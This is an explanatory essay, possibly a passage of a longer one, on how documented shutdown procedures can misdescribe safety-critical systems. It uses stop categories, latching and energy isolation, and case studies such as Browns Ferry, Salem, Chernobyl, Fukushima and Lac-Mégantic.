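# Do documented shutdown procedures match how safety-critical systems behave?

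## What a shutdown procedure claims

A shutdown procedure is a document that describes how to stop a system and what condition the system will be in afterwards. Operators keep these documents for reactors, refineries, aircraft, production lines and data centres, and a kill switch for an AI service would need one too. They range from a card beside a machine to several volumes of checklists. They matter most for safety-critical systems, whose malfunction can kill or injure people or do serious damage, because people working on these systems often have to act on the document without checking it first. For example, a mechanic who reaches into a machine has rarely traced the wiring herself, so she relies on the manual's statement that the machine is now off.

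A shutdown procedure can be inaccurate even when staff follow every step. If the machine differs from the one the manual describes, it may still be live after the crew finishes.

Shutdown vocabulary comes from several industries and is easiest to learn on one ordinary machine, such as an escalator in a department store. A motor drives the steps, a brake holds them still, and a controller in a cabinet under the landing switches both.

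### Four ways to stop an escalator

The red button at each escalator landing is an emergency stop, a manual control that halts dangerous motion or activity but does not necessarily remove all energy. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops on machines (ISO 13850), requires that a single human action trigger the stop, that it be available at all times and that it override the machine's other functions. The decision to press the button must not "require the consideration of the resultant effects". A shopper who sees a shoe caught in the steps should be able to press it without wondering what will happen to the other riders.

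On an escalator, a switch detects a jam where the steps slide under the metal comb at the top, and the controller stops the motor without anyone having to notice the shoe. In a power station or a refinery, engineers call such an automatic shutdown a trip. Robot manufacturers call it a protective stop, and the *Safety manual for robot* gives the example of a sensor that detects a person and halts the arm. ISO treats the emergency stop as a complement to such safeguards and forbids designers to use it as a substitute.

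In a process shutdown, operators or a control system take a whole installation down in a planned order. In a chemical plant, they might close the feed, let the reaction die away and stop the cooling pumps last, and doing this in a different order could be dangerous. Shutting down an escalator at closing time is a smaller example, in which staff rope off the lower landing, wait for the last rider to step off and then turn a key.

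The mechanic who arrives the next morning needs a stronger measure, energy isolation, which means physically separating a system from every energy source and securing it against reconnection. She opens the main switch, puts her own padlock on it and keeps the key. In the United States, the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, sets the rule for such work in *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (2019), which excludes push buttons and selector switches from the devices that count as isolating energy. J. J. Keller's *Power buttons not energy isolating devices* explains why an emergency stop is not normally enough. The button typically interrupts only a control circuit, the low-power wiring that controls the main switch, and leaves the supply connected. ISO also notes that an emergency stop cannot count as a measure against unexpected start-up.

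A warning tag on the switch is weaker than a padlock because anyone can ignore the tag. OSHA requires employers who use tags to teach workers that a tag may create "a false sense of security".

### From the button to the brake

A shutdown function is the whole chain of devices that carries out a stop: a sensor or button, logic, and a final element, which physically does the stopping. In a refinery the final element is often a valve, and in a reactor it is a set of control rods. An escalator has two, the brake and the switch that feeds the motor. An escalator manual for shop staff will probably mention only the red button and the stopped steps, although a fault anywhere between them is enough to make the instruction false.

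The chain exists to bring the machine to its safe state, the condition in which the designers judge that it no longer poses a danger. For the escalator, they chose steps at rest with the brake on. That choice is sensible, but it assumes things about who is standing on the steps and how quickly the steps stopped. Other machines need some of their equipment to keep running. A grinding machine may hold its workpiece with a magnetic chuck, an electrically powered clamp, and ISO notes that chucks and braking devices may have to keep operating during an emergency stop. Its standard also exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

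Whether an escalator stops when the power fails depends on a choice made early in its design. In a fail-safe design, loss of power causes the stop. Springs press the brake shut, and an electromagnet holds it open while the machine runs. If the current is cut, whether by the stop button or a damaged cable, the springs close the brake and the steps stop. In the opposite design, springs would hold the brake open and current would clamp it shut. That escalator would need power to stop, and a broken wire could go unnoticed until someone needed the brake.

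With fail-safe design, though, every brief power cut stops the escalator and jolts its riders. Where an unwanted stop would be dangerous or very expensive, engineers may prefer a stop that needs power, then add batteries, along with circuits that monitor the wiring. Fail-safe design also doesn't protect against every failure, such as a broken spring or a worn brake lining. Losing an energy source can even start a movement. OSHA warns in its technical manual on industrial robots that a leaking hydraulic line can lose pressure and let a robot arm drop on a worker.

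### Cut the power now, later or not at all

Machine builders classify stops by what happens to the power. The three categories come from IEC 60204-1, *Safety of machinery* (2016), the standard for the electrical equipment of machines. *Stop Categories*, a page from the manual of the robot manufacturer Universal Robots, sets them out in much the same way as the first three columns here.

| Category | What happens | Power to the drive afterwards | On the escalator |
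|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | Off | The brake clamps and the steps stop abruptly |
| 1 | The drive slows the machine under power, then power goes off | Off | The motor slows the steps smoothly, then the brake clamps |
| 2 | The drive stops the machine under power and power stays on | On | The steps stand still with the motor ready to run |

A category 0 stop, which engineers call an uncontrolled stop, depends on the fewest working parts of the three categories, but it may not be the safest. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that a robot arm may leave its programmed path during a category 0 stop, because each joint brakes as fast as it can, but keeps to the path during a category 1 stop. Cutting the power also does not stop a machine at once, so Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls, warns people to stay out of the machine's working area while it coasts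 down.

A category 1 stop is gentler but depends on more equipment, since the drive has to work properly for a little longer. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, describes the final power cut as time-delayed. On a machine with a simple timer, the power would go off when the delay ran out, whether or not the machine had braked properly.

Sources differ on whether an emergency stop may be of category 2. The catalogue overview of the ISO standard lists only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops, and wenglor rules out category 2 for stopping in the event of danger. But ABB's online help for one of its safety controllers describes a software block that can serve as an emergency stop of "category 1 or 2", given additional equipment. The standard is more authoritative than a help page, and ABB warns that its page is for quick reference only. Still, an engineer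 in a hurry could conclude from it that an emergency stop is allowed to leave the drive under power.

### Latch and reset

If someone twists the red button back out after the shopper has freed the shoe, nothing should move. A latch is logic that keeps the stop in force after the button is released or the cause has passed. A reset clears the latch, and should permit a restart without causing one. ISO requires this behavior for emergency stops. The stop must hold until a person deliberately resets it, start commands must have no effect until then, and the reset must not start the machine. For stops that a safeguard triggers, such as the switch at the comb, the clause *5.2.2 Manual reset function* of a related standard, ISO 13849-1, requires the stop to last until conditions for restarting are safe. Where the risk assessment calls for a manual reset, the clause also requires the reset to take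 a separate, deliberate action and to work only if all the safeguards are working.

On many modern machines the latch is a software setting. PLCnext, an industrial control platform, offers an emergency stop block with one parameter to block an automatic start when the controller powers up and another to block a restart after the stop. Two escalators with identical buttons and manuals could therefore behave differently when someone releases the button. Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards* leaves the customer to plan restart behaviour and advises that a further start action may be necessary after the reset. It also discloses a small departure from ISO 13849-1, which specifies a reset when the reset signal switches off. The company's block resets when the signal switches on.

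### The four claims

However long it is, a shutdown procedure commits its author to four claims about the system.

A shutdown procedure claims that the command takes effect, which means that pressing the button must act through the whole chain to the final element and reach all the equipment that the person pressing it has in mind. ISO uses the term "span of control" for the section of machinery that a button stops. Normally this is the whole machine, but designers may divide it where stopping everything would create new hazards, provided people can tell which button stops what. Stopping too little can also be dangerous. If a store has two escalators in a row and only the upper one stops, the lower one keeps delivering shoppers onto a crowded landing.

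Another claim is that the stopped condition is safe. This can be false even when the equipment stops exactly as designed, since an escalator that halts correctly may still throw its riders forward. Whether the claim is true also depends on circumstances, such as the number of riders, that the person at the button has no time to assess.

A shutdown procedure implies that a machine that appears to be off is off, which is not always true. Some escalators stand still when nobody is near and start when a rider approaches, so a passer-by can't tell them from escalators that staff have switched off. A lamp on the controller may not help, because it can show that the controller sent the stop command without showing that the steps stopped. OSHA counts a machine as energized even after disconnection if it still contains residual or stored energy, and a loaded escalator with a slack brake can run downhill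 without electricity. The OSHA rule lets an employer leave a machine's isolation procedure unwritten only if eight conditions are all met. Few large installations could meet them, since they require that the machine has no stored energy that could endanger anyone, that it has a single energy source, that isolating this source deactivates it completely, and that it has never caused an accident by starting unexpectedly.

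Another claim is that the system stays off until someone deliberately restarts it. For this to be true, the latch and every other barrier to starting must hold, so that restored power, a timer or a second control panel cannot set the steps moving. Unlike the other claims, this one covers a period of time, so a test at the moment of stopping is not enough to verify it.

### Four kinds of mismatch

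A claim can be false for different reasons. The following examples are all invented, and all concern the department store's escalator.

- The document was wrong from the start: according to the manual, the button on the lower landing stops both escalators, but the installer never connected it to the upper one.
- It became wrong after a change: the manual names breaker 4 as the one that isolates the escalator, which was true until an electrician moved the supply to breaker 7.
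- It is right only under conditions it does not state: the steps stop within one metre, as the manual promises, when a few people are riding down, and run on much further when the escalator is full.
- It is silent about something the system does: the manual contains no mention of the maintenance company's remote link, through which a technician in another city can restart the steps.

These mismatches require different checks. One thorough test on the day of installation would have exposed the unconnected button. The same test would have found nothing wrong with breaker 4, so catching that error requires a new check after every alteration. Checking the stopping distance requires a test with a full load, which someone has to think to run.

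OSHA's rule requires two relevant checks. First, employers must have each energy control procedure inspected at least once a year by an authorized employee who does not use it. The stated purpose is to ensure that people follow the procedure and the rule, so the inspection mainly compares what workers do with what a document says. Workers could pass it by locking breaker 4 as written, even if that is the wrong breaker. Second, the written procedure must include a test of whether the isolation has worked. If that test consists of trying to start the escalator after locking the wrong breaker, the steps will move and reveal the mistake, ideally before anyone has climbed inside.

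The remote link is the hardest to find because the manual doesn't mention it, so testers who check the manual line by line would miss it. To find it, someone would have to start from the machine and list everything that can set it moving.

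## When the stop command does not take effect

A stop command can be lost at any link in the shutdown function, or because a link lacks something it needs, such as electric current, a charged battery or an empty pipe. In failures at two reactors, on an airliner and on a drilling rig, investigators found that the command was lost at a different point each time.

### Browns Ferry 3: no room for the water

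Operators at Browns Ferry Unit 3, a boiling water reactor in Alabama, stop the chain reaction by driving 185 control rods into the core. A rapid insertion of all the rods is called a scram. A piston moves each rod, and the scram signal opens two valves per rod. One valve admits high-pressure water below the piston, and the other lets the water above it escape into the scram discharge volume, two sets of wide pipes east and west of the reactor. These pipes must be nearly empty when the scram begins. They hold about 3.3 gallons per rod, according to *Summary of the AEOD Analysis and Evaluation of Browns Ferry Unit 3*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) paper (Lanik, 1981). A full stroke pushes out only about 0.75 gallons, but reactor water also leaks past the seals and fills the rest within two minutes.

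The designers had foreseen that water might collect in the pipes unnoticed. The pipes drained into a small tank with six float switches. One switch was set to raise an alarm at 3 gallons, another to block rod withdrawal at 25, and the other four to scram the reactor at 50, when there was still supposed to be room for the discharge. The NRC describes this protection, including its redundant level sensing, as part of the unit's licensed design basis.

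On 28 June 1980 the operators were shutting the unit down to repair a leak and had reduced power to about a third. They then scrammed the reactor by hand, as the procedure required. The rods on the west side went in, but 76 on the east side stopped partway. The inspection report by the NRC (1980) lists the events that followed, timed to the second.

| Time | Command | Draining time before it | Rods not fully inserted afterwards |
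|---|---|---|---|
| 01:31:16 | First manual scram | None | 76 |
| 01:37:20 | Second manual scram | 94 seconds | 59 |
| 01:39:12 | Third manual scram | 53 seconds | 47 |
| 01:45:17 | Automatic scram | 160 seconds | 0 |

Blue lights on the control panel showed that both valves had opened for every rod, so the command had passed through the logic, the wiring and the valves. The pistons on the east side stopped because the water above them could not drain. Each time the operators reset the scram, the drains reopened and some water ran out, so the next scram pushed the rods a little further in. The operators also tried to drive the rods in individually, but an interlock that enforces a fixed order of rod movements at low power prevented this because the half-inserted rods were out of order.

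The first scram shut the reactor down as a whole, and the inspectors found no damage to the fuel, although the instrument readings did not rule out a continued chain reaction in part of the core. In *Fission Stories #107*, Lochbaum, writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, observes that the outcome might have been different if the reactor had needed to stop within seconds.

The timing showed that the pipes already held water when the first scram began. After earlier scrams, the discharge had taken at least 42 seconds to reach the 50-gallon switches, but this time it took about 19. Lanik also multiplied the normal drain rate of 11.6 gallons a minute by the time between scrams, and found that draining would have freed about 18 gallons of space before the second scram and 10 before the third. These volumes are close to what the observed rod movements would have needed. The same method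 suggests that the east pipes had only about 40 gallons free at the start, when they should have had roughly 300.

The float switches had not tripped the reactor because they measured only the water in the tank. A two-inch pipe, about 150 feet long and falling less than two feet, connected the east pipes to the tank on the west side. The tank's own drain was short and could empty it faster than the long pipe filled it, so the east side could flood while the tank stayed almost empty, even with every pipe clear. Lanik's office concluded that the high-level trip "did not and cannot provide protection" against this. A technician who tested the switches by filling the tank would have confirmed that they worked without learning whether there was water in the east pipes.

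Earlier successful scrams did not prove that the discharge space had been empty either. General Electric, which designed the reactor, found in tests that a rod still went fully in when the space was 40 percent smaller, so a scram could succeed with the system partly flooded. The inspectors also thought the east pipes had probably failed to drain after the previous scram, on 7 June. If so, water left from that successful shutdown led to the next failure. The utility cut open the drain and vent pipes and found no blockage, and nobody established why the water had stayed.

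The inspectors judged the plant's procedures adequate but noted that the procedures did not specifically cover these symptoms. Lanik is more critical and finds that the emergency instructions gave operators no guidance for a scram that failed partly or completely. The crew worked out the cycle of resetting and scramming for themselves. Five days later, in *Bulletin 80-17* (1980), the NRC told other plants with General Electric boiling water reactors to add the same cycle to their emergency procedures.

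### Salem 1: breakers that stuck

At Salem Unit 1, a pressurised water reactor in New Jersey, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. The current for the magnets runs through two circuit breakers in series, so opening either one drops the rods. Each Westinghouse breaker had two devices that could open it. The undervoltage device has a coil that is live while the reactor runs, and when the protection logic cuts the voltage, a lever lifts the breaker's trip bar. The other device, the shunt trip, opens the breaker when it receives current. Salem's automatic shutdown signal went only to the undervoltage devices, while the manual command went to both kinds of device, according to NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983).

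The design, as documented, was cautious. The automatic path was fail-safe because a loss of voltage should open the breakers, and only one breaker had to work.

On 22 February 1983, with the reactor at 20 percent power, the plant lost an electrical supply that its feedwater controls needed. The water in a steam generator fell to the level at which the reactor should trip automatically. The shift supervisor had already decided, about 20 seconds after the loss, to trip it manually. The operator accidentally pulled the handle off the switch, put it back and tripped the reactor. The manual command came at almost the same time as the automatic one, and nobody noticed that the automatic signal had failed to open either breaker.

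The company had no formal procedure for reviewing a trip, and it restarted the reactor. On 25 February, at 12 percent power, the water level fell too low again and both breakers stayed closed. According to the NRC, the operators tripped the reactor manually 25 seconds later. Dircks's *Salem Restart Evaluation* (1983) reports that they spent those seconds checking their instruments, because they did not trust the alarm panel on its own, and that they took about half an hour to realise that the automatic trip had failed. The next day, after questions from the NRC, the company re-examined the computer printout from 22 February and discovered the first failure.

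The delay could have been more serious at another time. NRC's *Issue 75 Generic Implications ATWS Events Salem Nuclear Plant* notes that a failure to scram can rupture a reactor's cooling system.

Westinghouse had known for nine years that the undervoltage device could stick. One stuck during a test at the H. B. Robinson plant in December 1973, and Westinghouse sent a technical bulletin in January 1974. A month later it replaced the bulletin with a letter, which the NRC reprinted after Salem. The letter recommended cleaning and inspecting the breakers every six months at first, and putting a little dry lubricant on the device's latch. It also withdrew the lubricant suggested in the January bulletin, which contained a thickened oil that would tend to collect dirt. The breaker's instruction manual cautioned against any relubrication in the field, so a technician who had only the manual would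 have left the latch dry, believing this was correct.

Salem's owner told the NRC that it had not known about either the bulletin or the letter. It had no maintenance procedure for the breakers and had done no preventive maintenance on them since they were installed. After one breaker stuck at Salem's other reactor in January 1983, workers cleaned, lubricated and readjusted the devices at Unit 1 while a Westinghouse representative watched, but they still did not follow the 1974 advice. The breakers were missing from the company's master equipment list, and the work order wrongly classed them as unrelated to safety, so the quality assurance department did not review the work.

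Routine testing had missed the problem, partly because workers tested each breaker through its undervoltage device, on which the automatic signal depended, only once every two months. They also operated the breakers every week through the shunt trip, which showed that the breakers could open but bypassed the undervoltage device and added to the wear. A latch that stuck only some of the time could also pass a test. Both breakers had opened properly on 20 February, two days before they failed together.

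The NRC staff concluded that the main cause was wear, accelerated by poor lubrication and maintenance, with dirt and too frequent operation among the contributing factors. The evidence only partly supports Westinghouse's view, which blamed maintenance and found no fault in the design or manufacture. The NRC's consultant, Franklin Research Center, noted rough latch surfaces and deviations from the manufacturing design, and Westinghouse itself had added a hand-finishing step for these surfaces in 1973. Someone had lubricated the devices after the event, which may have hidden the friction that investigators were looking for.

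The NRC had other plants test the same type of breaker. None reported a failure, but seven of the 28, like Salem, had not been following the 1974 maintenance letter.

### Qantas 32 and Deepwater Horizon: severed and crossed wires

Damage during a flight can disable the wiring used to shut down an aircraft's engines. On 4 November 2010 a turbine disc burst in one engine of Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 climbing out of Singapore. The crew returned and landed safely nearly two hours after take-off, then tried to shut down the outer engine on the same wing, which was still running. Pilots normally shut down an engine with its master switch, which closes valves in the fuel supply, and they can also cut off the fuel with its fire switch, but neither switch worked. Firefighters stopped the engine with water and foam more than two hours after the landing, while fuel leaked from the damaged wing.

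The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigated the accident. The engine's shutdown wiring ran along two separate routes, and fragments of the disc had cut both. No test before the flight could have found a fault, because none existed then. Testing shows whether the wires carry a signal at the time of the test, so engineers also have to study where the wires run and what might hit them to learn whether one accident could sever them all.

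On the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, the faults were present long before the accident. In April 2010, oil and gas escaped from the rig's well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded, killing 11 people. A blowout preventer, a stack of heavy valves for sealing the well, sat on the seabed. Its last resort was the blind shear ram, a pair of blades meant to cut through the drill pipe and close the hole. An emergency system was supposed to fire the ram automatically if the rig lost its power, communications and hydraulic connection to the seabed. Two control pods, called blue and yellow, could each do this on battery power.

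In its 2014 report on the blowout preventer, the US Chemical Safety Board found wiring and battery faults in both pods. In the blue pod, a wiring error had drained a battery and left the pod unable to operate the ram. In the yellow pod, someone had wired one of the two coils on a critical valve backwards, so the coils would have worked against each other. But a battery in that pod had also failed, which probably left only one coil with power and allowed the valve to open. The board concluded that the yellow pod therefore probably fired the ram on the night of the explosion. The ram still failed to seal the well because the drill pipe had buckled and lay partly outside the reach of the blades.

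The reversed coil would have been easy to miss because either coil can open the valve on its own, so a test that powers them one at a time will pass. Someone would have had to trigger the emergency sequence with both coils powered to find the error, and run that test on the pods' own batteries to find that the batteries were weak.

### Separate paths and tests of the whole chain

Salem had a second way to open its breakers, the shunt trip, and it worked, but only a person at the manual switch could use it. Engineers call a second means of stopping a diverse stop path if it works on a different principle, so that the same fault is unlikely to disable both. In July 1983 the NRC's Generic Letter 83-28 required plants with this type of design to send the automatic signal to the shunt trip as well. It also required separate tests of the two devices, because a test that triggers both cannot show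 which one opened the breaker.

The regulators also wanted protection that did not depend on the trip breakers. That same month, Minogue (1983), in *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram (ATWS)*, forwarded a staff paper recommending new rules for plants that fail to shut down after a foreseeable disturbance. The rule the NRC adopted in 1984 depends on the reactor type. Westinghouse plants such as Salem needed independent equipment to stop the turbine and start the backup feedwater supply. This equipment limits the consequences without stopping the chain reaction. According to Dircks, stopping the turbine within about a minute and a half of losing feedwater keeps the pressure within design limits even if the reactor does not trip. The rule required a separate scram system for pressurised water reactors from two other manufacturers, but not for Westinghouse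 plants. For boiling water reactors, the rule's text (reprinted by CustomsMobile) requires equipment that automatically trips the pumps circulating water through the core, which lowers the power.

Some of the NRC's advisers doubted that more hardware was the right response. According to minutes published by the NRC, W. Kerr, a member of its advisory committee, asked in June 1983 how a diverse scram system would fix a failure that the agency attributed to poor maintenance and poor management. The question was fair, because a company that neglects one set of breakers may neglect another. Still, a second device with a different mechanism gives some protection against an unnoticed mistake, and the shunt trips had worked twice in four days at a plant with no maintenance programme for its breakers.

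The NRC also addressed maintenance. Before Salem restarted, its owner had to write procedures for the breakers, correct its equipment list and set up a formal review of every trip. It also committed to collecting the current vendor documents for all its safety-related equipment. Ten years later, the NRC's *Information Notice No. 93-09* (1993) reported that the same type of undervoltage device had failed again and that Westinghouse had advised inspecting the others at Salem.

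Separation has to extend to everything the parts rely on. At Browns Ferry, the designers had spread four electrical groups of rods evenly across the core so that an electrical fault would not disable a whole side. But nearly all the rods on one side emptied into the same pipes, so enough water in those pipes could make them fail together, a common-cause failure. The pipes drained and vented through the plant's ordinary waste system, which was not designed to safety standards. Lanik's office recommended placing the tank with the switches directly under the discharge pipes, with a short, wide connection, and making the high-level trip independent of the drains and vents. NRC's *Issue 41 BWR Scram Discharge Volume Systems* gives 1985 as the scheduled completion date for the permanent changes across the industry.

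Tests improved when they started from the same point as a real command. Houston's *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1* describes the plant owner's proposal to test each undervoltage device every 31 days by simulating an automatic signal in the protection logic. Before each startup, staff also had to test the undervoltage devices, the shunt trips and the manual switches separately. Every six months they measured the force that each undervoltage device produced, which had to be at least twice the force needed to lift the trip bar. This could reveal a weakening device before it failed. After Browns Ferry, the NRC ordered one manual and one automatic scram at each operating plant of the same type, with most of the rods withdrawn, and checks for leftover water after every scram. However, the NRC staff rejected weekly shunt-trip tests at Salem because they would wear the breakers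 further.

Another objection to added stop paths is that each one can cause false trips, which stop the plant for no reason. A change that followed Browns Ferry illustrates the dispute. Air pressure holds the scram valves shut, so a complete loss of air opens them and scrams the reactor, as a fail-safe design should. But Lanik's office realised that a partial loss might let the outlet valves drift open just enough to leak water into the discharge pipes without moving the rods. At the higher leak rates the office considered possible, this could take only minutes to make a scram impossible. In January 1981 the NRC ordered plants to add an automatic scram on low air pressure. Lanik describes losses of control air as not uncommon, so the new trip was bound to act from time to time. But he expected that such a loss would usually disturb the plant enough to require a scram anyway, which makes the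 objection weak in this case.

Designers can reduce false trips by requiring agreement between channels. At Browns Ferry, a scram needed trip signals in both channels. During the event, at 01:36:12, a neutron monitor tripped one channel while operators were changing its range, and this "half scram" cleared without scramming the reactor. Requiring both signals prevents one faulty instrument from shutting down the plant, but it also means a real scram depends on both channels working, so each channel usually has several sensors that can trip it.

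## When stopping is itself dangerous

A shutdown can work as designed and still do harm. NPT Procestechnologie's *How safe are emergency shutdowns in real life?*, a trade article by engineering contractors, points out that some safe states are safer than others, and that a plant may pass through several dangerous conditions before it reaches its final state. When a pump trips, for example, liquid can flow backwards and overfill the vessels upstream.

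Even the final state may be safe only on a level track, say, or while some other equipment still has power.

### Chernobyl: a button that could speed up the reaction

Chernobyl Unit 4, in Soviet Ukraine, was an RBMK, a large reactor with graphite in its core and water flowing past the fuel in separate tubes. Operators controlled it with 211 neutron-absorbing rods, and an emergency button drove them into the core. Soviet safety rules required that the chain reaction be "automatically, quickly and reliably terminated" when the button was pressed.

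Most of the rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When operators raised a rod, the graphite kept water out of the space the absorbing part had left. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so keeping it out gave the rod a stronger effect. But when a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above it and below it. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed out the water below, and the chain reaction at the bottom of the core sped up because the absorbing part of the rod had not yet arrived. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, calls this effect a positive scram. The rods also moved slowly, taking 18 seconds to go all the way in.

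Whether the button slowed the reactor from the start depended mainly on how many rods were already partly inserted, which operators expressed as a margin counted in standard rods. A Soviet commission reported these results from research after the accident, and the IAEA reprinted its findings.

| Margin before the stop | What the emergency stop does at first |
|---|---|
| About 30 rods | Slows the reaction strongly |
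| About 15 rods, the permitted minimum | Slows it only a little in the first six seconds |
| 7 rods | Speeds it up for the first eight seconds |

On 26 April 1986 the operators were running a test at low power with almost all the control rods raised and the margin below the permitted minimum. They probably did not know its value. The computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes per calculation and became unreliable during the test. The operators also thought the minimum existed to help them keep the power even across the core. Nobody had told them that the emergency stop depended on the margin.

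Engineers had known about the effect since late 1983, when they measured it during the first start-up of a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and of Chernobyl Unit 4. The scientific manager of the RBMK programme warned that an emergency stop after a drop to half power might add to the reaction, and that closer analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. The chief design engineer informed the other RBMK plants and promised design changes, but made none before the accident. As a stopgap, he proposed that operators fully raise no more than 150 rods and keep the others at least half a metre inside the core. The plants did not adopt this limit, and it might not have helped, since the commission calculated that it would still have allowed a margin of only three to five rods. According to the IAEA, many people apparently believed that the conditions for a dangerous positive scram would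 never occur.

Nobody can be certain that the emergency stop destroyed the reactor. The IAEA's advisers consider it "probably a decisive contributory factor", but they list other possible triggers, including failing coolant pumps and a ruptured fuel channel. D'Angelo (1997), in *Sensitivity Study of the Positive Scram Effect*, recalculated the first seconds after the command, using a power distribution similar to the one the plant's computer had recorded about two minutes before the accident. The results agreed with the simulation annexed to the IAEA report but could not explain the signals of excessive power. This uncertainty matters little for judging the shutdown procedure, because operators could bring the reactor into a condition in which the emergency stop had the opposite of its documented effect.

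The discovery also changed the IAEA advisers' view of another safeguard. The operators had blocked an automatic trip that would have shut the reactor down when the turbine stopped. In 1986 the advisers wrote that this trip would have saved the reactor, but by 1992 they thought the trip might well have destroyed the reactor a little sooner.

### Fukushima Daiichi 1: valves that closed on loss of power

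A reactor needs cooling long after its chain reaction stops, because the radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat. At Unit 1 of Fukushima Daiichi, in Japan, two isolation condensers could provide this cooling without pumps. Steam from the reactor flowed through pipes in a tank of water, condensed and ran back. Each condenser's loop had four valves, two inside the containment (the sealed structure around the reactor) and two outside.

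If one of these pipes broke, steam from the reactor would escape, so a detection circuit closed the valves when it sensed a break. The circuit also sent the closing signal if it lost its own power. This is a fail-safe design, like an escalator brake that clamps when a cable breaks, and it makes sense if the main danger is a leak.

After the earthquake of 11 March 2011, the condensers started automatically at 14:52. TEPCO, which ran the plant, reports in *Evaluation of operating conditions of Isolation Condenser, Unit1* (2011) that the operators stopped both about 11 minutes later. They then used only condenser A, opening and closing one of its outer valves to control the pressure. That valve was already closed when the tsunami flooded the plant's electrical equipment at about 15:37. An operator could normally have reopened it from the control room, but the flooding had also cut power to the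 detection circuits, and another valve on the same loop closed.

Electric motors drove the valves, so a valve could close only if its motor still had power when the isolation signal arrived. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, in *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014), explains that the outcome depended on the order in which water reached the electrical panels. If a valve's detection circuit failed before its motor supply, the valve would close; otherwise it would stay open. The authority concluded that the signal closed one outer valve on each condenser and that the inner valves of condenser B very probably stayed open. It could not determine what happened to condenser A's inner valves, which mattered most that evening.

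When some indicator lamps came back on at 18:18, the operators saw that both outer valves of condenser A were closed. They opened the valves, and steam appeared. But the steam soon stopped, and at 18:25 they closed one valve again, partly because they feared the tank had lost its water. They reopened it at 21:30. In October TEPCO found the tank 65 percent full, compared with a little under 80 percent just after the earthquake, which suggests the condenser did only a little cooling after the tsunami.

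Investigators disagree about why the condenser provided so little cooling. The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimated that the loss of power closed the isolation valves almost completely and that the condenser did not work from then on. A government inquiry similarly concluded that the inner valves were not open far enough for full cooling. A parliamentary commission instead thought that hydrogen had clogged the condenser's narrow tubes. But the hydrogen would have come from fuel that had already overheated, so it does not explain the loss of cooling earlier in the afternoon.

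*Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter*, a book chapter on the accident, calls the valve logic "a fail-dangerous system under such situation". The designers had to choose one response to a loss of power, and they chose to close the valves, which suited a broken pipe. It was the wrong response for a plant that had lost its other means of cooling.

### Lac-Mégantic: the engine that supplied the brakes

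At about 22:50 on 5 July 2013, a locomotive engineer working alone parked a freight train for the night on a slope at Nantes, Quebec. The train's 72 tank cars carried about 7.7 million litres of crude oil. He applied the hand brakes on seven vehicles and the air brakes on the locomotives, and left the lead locomotive running. Its compressor maintained the air pressure, so the train's safety partly depended on that engine continuing to run.

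The locomotive caught fire later that evening. Firefighters stopped the engine with its emergency fuel cut-off, which put out the fire, and switched off the electrical breakers in the cab. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Runaway and main-track derailment* (2014) notes that these actions followed the railway's instructions. With the compressor off, air leaked from the brakes. In the hour after the shutdown, pressure in the locomotives' brake cylinders fell from 69 to 27 pounds per square inch, and the train began to roll. It derailed in the town of Lac-Mégantic, where the oil caught fire and 47 people died.

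The cars had their own air brakes, which should apply when the pressure drops in the pipe running along the train. This protects a train that breaks in two, since the pressure then falls suddenly. At Nantes the engineer had released these brakes, and the pipe lost only about one pound per square inch per minute. The board repeated the leak on a similar train and found that the pressure dropped too slowly to apply the cars' brakes.

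The railway's rules accounted for air leaking from the brakes. Crews were not to depend on the air brakes to hold a parked train, and they had to apply at least nine hand brakes on a train of 70 to 79 cars. They also had to release all the air brakes and check that the hand brakes alone held the train. The engineer made this check with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so it could not show whether the hand brakes were strong enough. The instructions that the firefighters followed would have been safe for a properly secured train, but their safety depended on this check, which the engineer had done wrongly about an hour earlier.

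### Refineries: explosions during shutdown

Unlike the firefighters at Nantes, who had to act within minutes, a refinery can prepare for a maintenance shutdown months in advance. On 26 April 2018, Husky Energy's refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, was shutting down its fluid catalytic cracking unit, which uses hot powdered catalyst to break heavy oil into lighter products. The catalyst circulates between a reactor containing flammable hydrocarbons and a regenerator containing air. The hydrocarbons and air must not mix, but the changes in flow and pressure during a shutdown can remove the usual separation between them. At Superior, leaking valves between the two vessels let air into the reactor.

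Two vessels further along the process exploded at 9:58 a.m. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *FCC Unit Explosion and Asphalt Fire at Husky Superior Refinery* (2022), fragments flew up to 1,200 feet, and one punctured a tank of hot asphalt. The asphalt spread through the refinery and caught fire two hours later. The accident injured 36 workers, and the city evacuated more than 2,500 residents.

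The board examined the refinery's shutdown procedure, which staff had annotated for the 2018 shutdown, and compared the actual flows with those that UOP, a refinery technology company, recommends. In a typical shutdown, steam in the reactor forms a barrier between the air and the hydrocarbons, and a continuous flow of gas purges the tall column that separates the products. The refinery lacked instruments to show whether the steam barrier was in place, so even careful operators could have had trouble. The board identified weaknesses in safeguards for shutdowns and other changes of operating state, and treated the written procedures, hazard analysis and operator training as parts of the wider problem.

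A similar unit at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, exploded in 2015 after staff had put it into what they regarded as a safe mode. According to NPT Procestechnologie, they had stopped the feed and the air, closed the valves between the vessels and injected steam into the reactor, but one of the valves leaked. When steam began escaping from a joint that workers had opened for maintenance, staff reduced the steam flow, and hydrocarbons flowed back and mixed with air. The mixture reached an electrical dust-removal unit that was still switched on, and exploded. The safe mode had depended on the steam, so reducing the flow removed the protection even though no one had given a command to restart the unit.

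### Cars and robots that stop in the wrong place

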